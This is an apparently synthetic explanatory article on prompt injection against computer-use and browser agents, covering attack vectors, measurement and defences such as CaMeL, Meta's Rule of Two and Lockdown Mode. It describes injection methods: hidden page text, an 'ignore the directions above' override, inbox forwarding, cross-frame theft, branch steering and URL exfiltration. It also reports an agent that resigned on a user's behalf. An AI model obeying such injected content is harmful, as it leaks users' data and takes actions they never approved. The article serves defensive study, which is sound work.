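# Prompt injection and web-browsing risks for computer-use agents, and why developers train them without live internet access

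## How a computer-use agent works and how a web page can hijack it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software much as a person would, by viewing screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works inside a web browser and often reads a page's code as well as its image. People use these agents for tasks that would otherwise take a lot of clicking, such as filling in forms, comparing products, drafting replies to email, or looking things up in an old company website that no other software connects to.

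Anyone who can put text on a page that a computer-use agent reads can try to redirect the agent, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. An agent can also take actions on real websites that nobody approved, even with no attacker involved. These problems are easy to confuse because both end with the agent doing something its user did not want. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, kept its first computer-use model off the internet during training. *Developing a computer use model*, the company's 2024 announcement, gives only "safety reasons" for the decision, which could cover either problem.

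### The observe-and-act loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a user who asks for a picture of a cat to be saved to the desktop. The developer's program sends the model this request and a list of 17 available actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. The model has no direct connection to the computer, so it can only return output that includes commands for the program to carry out. In the example, it returns a command to left-click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top, then one to take a screenshot. The program clicks, captures the screen and sends the picture back. The model uses the new picture to choose its next actions. It might return a batch of commands to click near the top of the browser window, type a search for cat pictures and take another screenshot. The cycle repeats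 until the model replies in ordinary text without a command, or until the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

The model works from a series of screenshots. Anthropic compared this to a flipbook and warned that the model could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two screenshots. The company also had to train the model to count pixels accurately so that it could judge how far to move the mouse.

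The same loop has a compact formal description, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, give in the course of building a test of shopping agents. Call the user's request $x$. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and produces an action $a_t$. It chooses that action from the whole history so far:

$h_t = \{x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t\}$, and $a_t = A(h_t)$, where $A$ is the agent.

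The user's request $x$ is a single item in $h_t$, often one sentence long. Each step adds another observation, and on the open web, strangers wrote most of the content in those observations. Because of how language models process text, the agent cannot reliably treat $x$ as an instruction and the observations only as information. An attacker who controls part of one observation therefore has some influence over every later action.

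### What the agent receives and what a person sees

A screenshot is the simplest kind of observation. It shows layout, pictures and colours, and it leaves out whatever lies further down the page.

A browser agent can also request the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers build for screen-reading software. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives a sample tree in which each line names an element and gives it a reference, such as ref_2 for a link called "Getting started" and ref_3 for a text box called "Search docs". The model can click on ref_2 without having to find the link in a picture. The tree often has nothing useful on content that a page draws as graphics, or on the inside of frames (pages embedded in other pages) that come from another site, so the agent uses screenshots for those. Another option returns the page's visible text and favours the main article, which suits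 long documents but discards the layout.

None of these matches what a person sees, and an attacker can exploit the difference. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents, one of them in two modes, for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). All eight configurations read parts of the page outside the visible area. Three of them, ChatGPT Atlas in both modes and Claude for Chrome, also read elements that the page's code marked as hidden, which a person would not see even after scrolling through the whole page. The tests recorded only what each agent did at the time, so an agent that didn't read hidden elements may still have been able to.

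An agent that works only from images has the same problem, because an image can contain text that a person cannot make out. The browser company Brave reported a case in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025). There are also much cruder tricks, such as making the text one pixel high.

A person can also see parts of a page that the agent does not. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design for Google's browser that withholds from the model any frames unrelated to the task, such as a banner advert.

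### What prompt injection is

The name "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an order to ignore the directions above and output a silly phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase, even when Goodside's request warned it at length that the text might contain such a trick. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) argued that this was a security hole and proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on websites that paste whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a piece of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language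 models, but added a note in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current designs.

In Goodside's examples, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that a third party could also be the attacker. Once a model fetches web pages or opens email, an attacker can leave instructions where the model is likely to find them, without access to the user's computer or account. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant. When people discuss agents, "prompt injection" now usually means the indirect form. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines the attack as instructions in external content that try to make the model do something the user did not ask for.

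In misuse, unlike prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from the user. If a user tells an agent to flood a forum with spam, the developer has to make the agent refuse its own user. Anthropic's 2024 announcement treats misuse and prompt injection as separate problems with separate countermeasures. Jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety rules, falls under misuse. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection dismiss prompt injection as a matter of chatbots embarrassing their makers, and so leave their own users exposed.

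The harm sometimes falls on people other than the user. Wang and colleagues give the example of a planted product review that steers a shopping agent towards one seller. The buyer may still get an acceptable product, but competing sellers lose a sale and the shop's rankings become slightly less trustworthy.

### Where the text can sit

An attacker can plant a prompt injection in almost any web content that a stranger can write. They can build a website and push it up the search results, or put a comment, social media post or product review on a site that the user trusts. Parker also lists third-party frames, and says that Google's own testing prioritizes user posts and adverts because both reach so many people. In all these cases, the attacker has to wait for an agent to visit the page.

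With email, an attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to visit a page, because they can send the text straight to the victim's inbox. A calendar invitation works the same way if the agent reads the calendar. Shared documents and code that a programmer imports from elsewhere can also carry instructions. Greshake and colleagues built an example that placed them inside an image. They also described attacks in stages, where a short piece of text on the page tells the model to fetch longer instructions from another address, which leaves less on the page for anyone to notice. The attacker may not need to spell out the steps, since in the researchers' trials a model given only a goal sometimes worked out how to pursue it.

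The wording of these attacks has changed since 2022. According to OpenAI, an early attack could be as simple as a direct instruction to AI agents in a Wikipedia article, while the most effective recent ones resemble the scams that criminals use on office workers. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack to OpenAI that worked half the time in testing. It was written as a routine email about a company restructuring, with action items and an assurance that the assistant was authorised to proceed.

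### An example from start to finish

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the release announcement for a browser agent, outlines an attack on a user who wants help with email. The table fills in the steps, using two terms from security engineering. The source is where untrusted content enters a system, and the sink is the capability through which that content could do harm.

| Step | What happens | What could stop the attack |
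|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The user asks the agent to draft replies to today's email. The browser is already signed in to the mail service. | The user gives the agent access that allows it to save drafts but not to send. |
| 2. Observation (the source) | The agent opens the messages. One comes from a stranger and contains a line asking AI assistants to forward the rest of the inbox to an outside address. | A probe, a small detector that the developer has trained, scans the message and warns the model about it. |
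| 3. Model output | The line is now part of the history, next to the user's request. The model outputs a click on "Forward", the outside address and a click on "Send". | Training on earlier attacks leads the model to ignore the line. |
| 4. Check | The commands reach the program that controls the browser. | An action classifier, a separate model, compares them with the request. The user asked for drafts, so it blocks the forwarding. |
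| 5. Action (the sink) | The program clicks "Send" and the mail leaves. | The program pauses first and shows the user what is about to go out, and to whom. |
| 6. New observation | The agent goes back to the inbox and finishes the drafts. | It is too late to stop anything, though a log of the agent's steps would let the user find out. |

The attacker never needs a password. The mail service receives a request from a browser with a valid login, just as it would if the user had forwarded the messages by hand. The user comes back to finished drafts and has no reason to suspect anything. Wang and colleagues call this outcome "stealthy parasitism", and because of it they score the attack's success separately from damage to the user's task.

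Each of these defences has a weakness. Screening at step 2 struggles with messages like the restructuring email, because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie. OpenAI says that filters between the agent and the outside world do not usually catch such attacks. The check at step 4 avoids that difficulty if the checking model never reads the message. Google's version receives only a description of the proposed action, so the attacker's text cannot reach it directly. However, the check is less reliable when the user's request is broad. Forwarding the inbox is plainly outside a request for drafts, but if the user had told the agent to "deal with my email", some forwarding might be legitimate, and the classifier would have less basis for judging it.

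The confirmation at step 5 can come too late. A model can return several commands together, so the commands to click "Forward", enter the address and click "Send" may all arrive in one batch. If the program asks the user only after running the whole batch, the email has already been sent. Anthropic therefore tells developers to ask for the user's confirmation before each action.

### The lethal trifecta

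By Willison's rule of thumb, an agent is open to this kind of theft if it has all three parts of what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick such an agent into sending them the user's secrets. If any one part is missing, the theft fails, because the agent has no private data to steal, never reads the attacker's instructions, or cannot send the data out.

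An agent with full access to an email account has all three parts of the trifecta in a single tool. The inbox is private, anybody can write to it, and the account can send messages. Even if the account is blocked from sending email, an agent has many other ways to send data out. It can load an image from an attacker's server using a web address that contains the stolen text, or display a link containing that text for the user to click. A browser agent that can open any address can in principle send data anywhere, so it is hard to remove this ability and keep the agent useful.

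The rule covers only data theft. An injected review that leads an agent to buy the wrong thing, or a message that gets it to delete files, does harm without stealing any data. The source-and-sink analysis is the better guide for those cases, since a sink can be any capability that an attacker could use to cause harm, including payment and deletion.

### The same-origin policy

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code from one origin from reading another origin's data. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* defines an origin as the combination of scheme (such as http), domain and port number. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's code cannot read the account page, even if the attacker's site embeds that page in a frame.

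But the rule applies to the code of web pages, whereas the agent sees what the user sees, which may include both sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how an attacker could exploit this. The user visits the attacker's page, which loads the bank's page in a frame, and asks the agent for a summary. Text on the attacker's page tells the agent to include the frame's contents in the summary and enter the result into a form. The agent complies, and the form submits itself, sending the account details to the attacker without any code from the attacker's page reading the frame. For this to work, the bank's page has to permit embedding, and its cookie settings have to let the user stay logged in inside the frame. A malicious advert can also use this method against the page around it.

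Four of the eight configurations in their tests read frames from other origins: Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. They conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Brave goes further and calls the policy irrelevant once an assistant acts with the user's logins. That is a fair description of an agent that reads across sites and follows what it reads, but it is too strong as a general statement. The other four configurations did not read embedded frames, and the policy still restricts ordinary page code in all of these browsers.

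### How researchers measure success and failure

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues adapts 13 templates for indirect injections to 12 product categories, which makes 156 cases. The published totals imply three runs of each case, or 468 attempts for every pairing of agent and model. Success rates across the pairings ranged from 41.67% (195 successes) to 68.59% (321 successes). An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's objective through an action, so writing about complying without acting would not count.

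Other tests count attempts differently, which changes the success rate. In its recent tests, Anthropic reports the success rate among attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes finishes its task without opening the page that contains the injection. If 1,000 attempts produce 50 successes but only 500 reach the model, the success rate is 5% of all attempts, or 10% of those that reached the model.

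The choice of attacks matters at least as much. Fixed attacks, which are written in advance and do not change in response to the defence, make it easy to compare models, but they become outdated, particularly once developers have trained against similar ones. Anthropic retired its first browser test after no attack in it succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without extra safeguards. On a newer test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers (people a developer engages to attack its own systems), 3.8% of the attacks that reached the same model succeeded, again without extra safeguards.

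In an adaptive attack, a person or program revises the attack according to how the agent responds. Adaptive attacks usually succeed more often than fixed ones, partly because the attacker tries repeatedly. If each try has a probability $p$ of working and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries works is $1 - (1 - p)^k$. With $p$ at 1% and 100 tries, that is about 63%. A real attacker also learns from failures, so later tries should do better. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist an attacker who can keep trying. For the same reason, Willison criticizes products that advertise a 95% catch rate, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

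A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by blocking everything. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless pages or actions that a defence wrongly flags, shows how much it disrupts ordinary use. Even a low rate produces many false alarms, because most pages are harmless. If one page in 100,000 contained an injection and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, the user would see about a thousand false alarms for every real attack, and would probably stop reading the warnings long before the real one appeared.

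## Why models confuse data with commands, and designs that limit the damage

### One stream of tokens

A language model takes its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of web pages, as well as screenshots, which the model converts into a similar form. The model then predicts what comes next. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the user's words more authority than a stranger's. The model usually behaves as trained, but nothing in the sequence forces it to, so a sentence on a web page can affect the output in the same way as a sentence from the user.

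*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, objects to the analogy with SQL injection that gave prompt injection its name. Sending a visitor's text separately from the command stops SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and data differently. A language model has no equivalent distinction. For example, a recruiter's system might ask a model whether a CV meets the job requirements when the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model processes both the recruiter's question and the hidden line as tokens that influence the next token.

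Developers can try to detect injections, train models to prioritise instructions over data, or mark which parts of the input are data. David C thinks these methods make attacks harder, but he describes them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes this point formally about "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. If the marking never makes two different texts identical, a worst-case model could undo it and follow instructions in the original text. Spotlighting therefore protects an agent only as far as its model treats marked text as data, which developers have to establish through training and testing.

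David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they cannot fully fix a language model. He says they should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and should consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

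OpenAI came to a similar conclusion two weeks later. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the problem to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", mainly because attackers will keep adapting. It adds that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. OpenAI still hopes that users will one day trust its agent as they would a security-aware colleague, and it relies heavily on finding new attacks before criminals do. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, says that such testing catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying dynamic.

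Neither organisation has proved that a complete fix is impossible. David C says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", and his argument concerns current language models, whereas a future design might process instructions and data separately. The single-stream argument explains why nobody can guarantee that today's models will resist injection, but it doesn't predict how often a particular model will fail, and a well-trained one might fail very rarely.

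### The comparison with people

People also receive instructions and information through the same eyes and ears. Con artists exploit this, but companies still let employees read email from strangers. By this argument, a model only needs to be about as hard to deceive as a competent person.

OpenAI's article on designing agents compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to the worker and some may make threats, and the employer expects a few to succeed. Other systems therefore cap each customer's refunds and flag likely phishing emails. A customer who fools the worker still gets an undeserved refund, but the cap limits how much the employer loses.

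This is a good argument for giving agents limited powers. It is a weaker defence of an agent that operates a signed-in browser, because the user's logins may give it access to email, files and payments at once. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), which advises businesses, makes the related point that a valid credential might let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent has authority to take.

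Models can also fail in ways a person probably wouldn't. OpenAI trained a language model to search for attacks on its browser agent. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, resigned on the user's behalf and never wrote the reply. A human assistant might pay a fake invoice, but would probably ask the user before sending a resignation letter. OpenAI has since trained the agent against such attacks, so this one may no longer work.

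Attacks on models also scale more easily than cons on people. Copies of the same model respond in much the same way, so an attacker can practise on their own account and then use whatever works against everyone else's agent, whereas a con artist who fools one clerk has to start again with the next. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would. Even if it does, a rare weakness could affect many users at once.

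### What a low failure rate means over many attempts

By the previous section's formula, $1 - (1 - p)^k$, an attacker with $p = 1\%$ has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. If better training cuts $p$ to 0.3%, the chance falls to about 26%, but an attacker who makes 231 attempts still has about a 50% chance. A developer would need to cut $p$ to about 0.01% to keep the chance over 100 attempts below 1%.

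These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If one attack in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but someone who picks an attack at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. More generally, when attacks differ in strength, repeating one chosen at random has at most the chance of success that the formula gives for the average rate.

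Agents' results on ordinary tasks show how much less repeated attempts can achieve than they would if each were independent. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave agents several attempts at each task. One agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the screen, completed 28.4% of 109 tasks on the first attempt. If every attempt had been independent and every task equally hard, it would have completed about 81% within five attempts, but it completed 56.9%. Some tasks were harder than others, and some planning models wrote much the same plan each time, so a retry tended to fail for the same reason. The outcomes of repeated attacks on a model may be correlated in a similar way.

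Attackers benefit from adapting their injections to how an agent responds. OpenAI's automated attacker sends a draft injection to a simulator, receives a record of how the target agent reasoned and acted, and revises the draft several times before choosing a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, but they can watch what it does. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack and the early failures may reveal it. Because attackers and defenders can both learn from earlier attempts, the 63% figure is only an illustration, and the true chance could be higher or lower.

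The expected number of victims is the same whether or not the agents fail independently. If 100 people's agents read a malicious page and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is one. With 100,000 agents and a 0.3% chance each, it is 300. For a developer with millions of users, the expected number is probably the more useful calculation.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading anything

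Some designers assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, so they try to limit the damage. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can give reliable guarantees with current models, so their designs restrict what the agent can do.

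In one of these designs, the agent writes its whole plan before it reads any outside content. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An attacker who has put instructions in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but they can still change the email's text, because it comes from the calendar.

Debenedetti and colleagues built a more elaborate version, CaMeL, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL would handle it as follows:

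1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email but never shows it to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and looks for the address. It has no tools, so an injection can't make it send or delete anything. At worst, it returns the wrong address.
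4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email that a stranger could have written, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients and this address isn't one of them, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

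Willison had proposed the pair of models in 2023, without the labels. Debenedetti and colleagues found that his design allows an attack, which the labels are meant to catch. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can get text into those notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

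Dongol checked small formal models of these designs with Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies mathematical proofs. His test compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls but never obeys untrusted content. An agent passes if an attacker can't use injections to learn anything that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. The two-model design fails without labels. With labels like CaMeL's, it passes for every way of obeying injections that the proof covers, provided the attacker can't see which requests the controls refuse. Another labelled agent fails because the path its plan takes depends on the quarantined model's output, so the choice of path leaks information.

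In Dongol's model, the labelled agent also refuses to send the honest reply the user wanted. Real systems can make exceptions, but somebody has to write and maintain the policies. If the system handles unclear cases by asking the user, it may ask so often that the user starts approving everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. CaMeL also struggles when the necessary steps are in the untrusted content. If the user says "do what this email asks", the privileged model can't write a plan without reading the email.

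### Adapting CaMeL to a screen

A computer-use agent normally looks at the screen before each action, so the model that chooses the actions also reads any untrusted content on it. Dongol excludes such agents from his proofs because they lack a plan that could serve as a reference. Adapting CaMeL to computer-use agents means writing the plan without seeing the screen.

Clicks are also harder to check against a policy than commands such as sending an email. An email command specifies the action and the recipient, so the interpreter can check both, but a click at a given position could log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is there at the time. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out CaMeL's labels and policies and kept only the separation between the two models.

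The privileged model writes a long plan with branches for the situations likely to arise. In a typical step of a browsing task, a quarantined model might describe the screen. A second call to a quarantined model then compares the description with a prediction in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false. If the answer is true, the interpreter follows the branch for closing a banner, requests the button's position and clicks there. The privileged model never receives the description, the answer or the position.

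Foerster and colleagues compared these screen-based plans with the ones that CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use clearly defined tools instead of a screen. The AgentDojo plans averaged about 52 lines of code, 5 tool calls and 4 branches. The screen-based plans averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan was fallback steps that a given run never used.

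They tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. The table covers the tasks that each model had solved as an ordinary agent, without the separation, and shows how many it could still solve with the new design.

| Model that reads the screen | Tasks solved by the ordinary agent | Solved by the new design in one attempt | Solved within five attempts |
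|---|---|---|---|
| UITars-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

Foerster and colleagues report that Claude retained up to 57% of the ordinary agent's performance. That figure allows five attempts and assumes that something can pick out the successful one. For a user who runs the agent once, the 28% figure is a better estimate. The ordinary Claude agent scored 37.7% on the benchmark, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps. Foerster and colleagues attribute the lower score to their limit of 15 steps per task.

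The paper also reports a 19% improvement for small open-source models, but that figure has the same weakness. On the full benchmark, the new design with UITars scored 29.0% within three attempts, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary agent. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. Without those, the new design solved 77 of 339 tasks within three attempts but only 51 in one, and the ordinary agent solved 60.

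Better planning models may narrow the gap. On the same 60 tasks, changing the model that reads the screen changed the five-attempt score by only 3.3 percentage points. The choice of planner mattered more. In a smaller test of nine planners, GPT-5 did best, solving 12 of 17 tasks. All of these models date from 2025, so newer ones might do considerably better.

The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a similar system that consults the planner again at every step but hides untrusted content from it. It solved about as many tasks but multiplied token use by 29.6.

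In return, an attacker can't add an action that the plan doesn't contain. They can still influence which branch the agent takes, an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one example, an advert imitates a cookie banner. The plan includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the quarantined model finds the fake button. The agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website, even though no instruction from the attacker reached the planner.

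Checking the page's code against the screenshot stopped this attack for simple banner adverts, where the code labelled the frame as an advertisement. It failed for adverts whose own code could present the frame as a cookie banner. Asking a second model to confirm each click raised token use to 6.57 times the normal level, and the second model struggled to block fake banners without also blocking real ones. In another attack, small changes to an advert's pixels got past even the strictest version of this check. More harmful results are harder to achieve. Redirecting a bank transfer, for example, would require the attacker to coordinate the manipulation of several steps in a specific plan.

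### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can also restrict an agent's access without changing how it plans. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tells developers to allow an agent no more than two of three properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

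The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase, so the rule applies to more than data theft. An ordinary agent in a signed-in browser has all three properties. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could read messages only from trusted senders (BC), work in a test environment with no real data (AC), or send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (AB). For a browser agent that does research, Meta suggests AC. The agent can visit any site and fill in forms, but it runs in a sandbox without the user's logins and with little private information beyond the initial request. Without those logins, it can't check the user's orders or reply to their messages. OpenAI's Atlas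 browser has a similar logged-out mode, which OpenAI recommends for any task that doesn't need the user's accounts.

The rule keeps an injection from leading to the theft or misuse of private data. It doesn't stop the injection itself, so an AB agent can still give the user false information, and an AC agent can still post spam. Meta acknowledges these limits and adds that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. It also expects the rule to suit some popular uses poorly, such as background agents, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta gives examples of these drawbacks but doesn't measure how many tasks the rule would block.

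Meta lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web without private data and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens an internal system. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent reads an untrusted email, gives up the ability to send messages, and then reads a secret. The secret is safe, but before the agent gives up that ability, an injection in the email can make it send out any private information already in its memory. Dongol found that the agent is secure if it gives up the ability before it reads anything untrusted, and his proofs suggest the same condition for Meta's agents. His agents follow fixed plans and Meta's need not, but both could leak in this way if they start with private information in memory.

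A person's approval also has to be specific. In another of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, approves a reply, but her approval permits the agent's next message whatever it contains. The injection makes the agent send a different message first, containing Alice's private data. This uses up her approval, so the agent never sends her reply. If Alice instead approves the exact message, the injection can make the agent send only that text.

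### Chrome's limits on websites

An agent that reads across sites weakens the separation that the same-origin policy provides. Parker describes a plan to restore some of it in Chrome by giving the agent two lists of origins for each task. The agent can read from origins on the first list and can both read from and act on those on the second.

Suppose an agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and adds them to a basket at an online supermarket. The recipe site would go on the read-only list and the supermarket on the read-write list. If an attacker had planted an instruction in the recipe's comments, the agent might buy the wrong ingredients, but it couldn't open the user's bank account or post anything to the attacker's website, because neither site is on a list. The browser could enforce this by withholding content from unlisted origins, regardless of the model's output.

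A separate component, the gating function, decides which origins are relevant to the task. Like Chrome's action classifier, it receives no web page content. When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a model checks whether the visit fits the task. The browser can strictly enforce the lists of relevant origins, but a model decides what goes on them. A vague request would probably justify a longer list.

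The lists don't help when the attack and its target are on the same site. In the email example from the previous section, the attacker's message, the user's private messages and the "Send" button are all in one webmail service. An agent that can read and act on that service has everything the attacker needs. Chrome tries to handle this by asking the user before it sends a message or makes a purchase.

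Chrome's first version simplified the full design by keeping only the list of origins that the agent could both read and act on. Parker said Google would adjust the system to reduce unnecessary friction, but gave no figures for how often it interrupted legitimate tasks. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the conditions for stealing data across origins still existed in Chrome with Gemini if a prompt injection succeeded.

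### Link checks and Lockdown Mode

An agent that browses the web can't avoid untrusted sources, so OpenAI puts many of its controls at the sink, the point where an action could do harm. It says an agent should never silently take a dangerous action or send out sensitive information. According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT are attempts to get private information from a conversation to a third party, and the model's safety training usually leads it to refuse. A system called Safe Url covers cases where the training fails.

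Safe Url deals with web addresses that contain stolen data, which an attacker can read in their server's logs. A list of trusted websites wouldn't fully solve this, because many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, and an attacker could use one to get the request past the check and on to their own server.

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is already public. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an index of web pages compiled by a crawler that has no access to any user's conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, it was published independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain that user's secrets, and the agent can open it automatically. If it isn't, the system directs the agent to another site or warns the user before opening it. Chrome similarly restricts addresses written by the model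 to known public ones.

OpenAI claims only that this stops the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address. A page in the index can still contain lies or a prompt injection. An attacker might also learn private information from which pages the agent opens. They could publish 26 pages, one for each letter, wait for the crawler to index them, and have the agent open the pages that spell out a password. The order of the visits would reveal the password even though every address is public. Dongol proves that a simpler agent, which uses a secret to choose a page to read, leaks the secret if the attacker can see its choice. A developer could make such attacks harder by limiting or monitoring unusual sequences of visits.

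OpenAI doesn't say how many legitimate links trigger a warning. New pages and personalised links seem likely to trigger one, since a public crawler may never have seen them. One reason the company rejected a short list of approved sites is that frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking.

Lockdown Mode is a much stricter setting for ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live web request leaves OpenAI's network. The attacker's server never receives a request, so the attacker can't learn anything from the addresses or the order of visits. The setting also limits or turns off images in responses, file downloads, live connections to other services,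 and Deep Research, a feature that searches many sources.

Even Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent prompt injection. It targets the last stage of data theft, when the information leaves. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes OpenAI's guidance that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response. An organisation can also allow particular apps to keep working in the mode, and each app that can send data outside could give an attacker another route.

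Willison likes the design of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode because it doesn't rely on a model to spot attacks. He also infers from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's defaults don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI says most users don't need it but recommends it for people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams. Lockdown Mode turns off Agent Mode, the feature that lets ChatGPT click and type on websites, so those users have no browser agent.

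## Controlled experiments with fixed and adaptive attacks

Limits such as Lockdown Mode exist because some injections get past the model. Researchers measure how many by attacking agents on copied or invented websites, where a successful attack harms nobody. Their published success rates range from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of the variation comes from how hard the attacker tried, how recent the model was, and what the researchers counted as a success.

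### Starting an attack and finishing it

In 2024, Zhang, Yu and Yang put pop-ups on agents' screens with instructions to click on them, and measured the share of steps at which the agent did. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) gives their headline result as 86%, for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers didn't follow the agent beyond the click, so the figure shows how easily a pop-up can distract an agent, but not whether the agent would then do something harmful.

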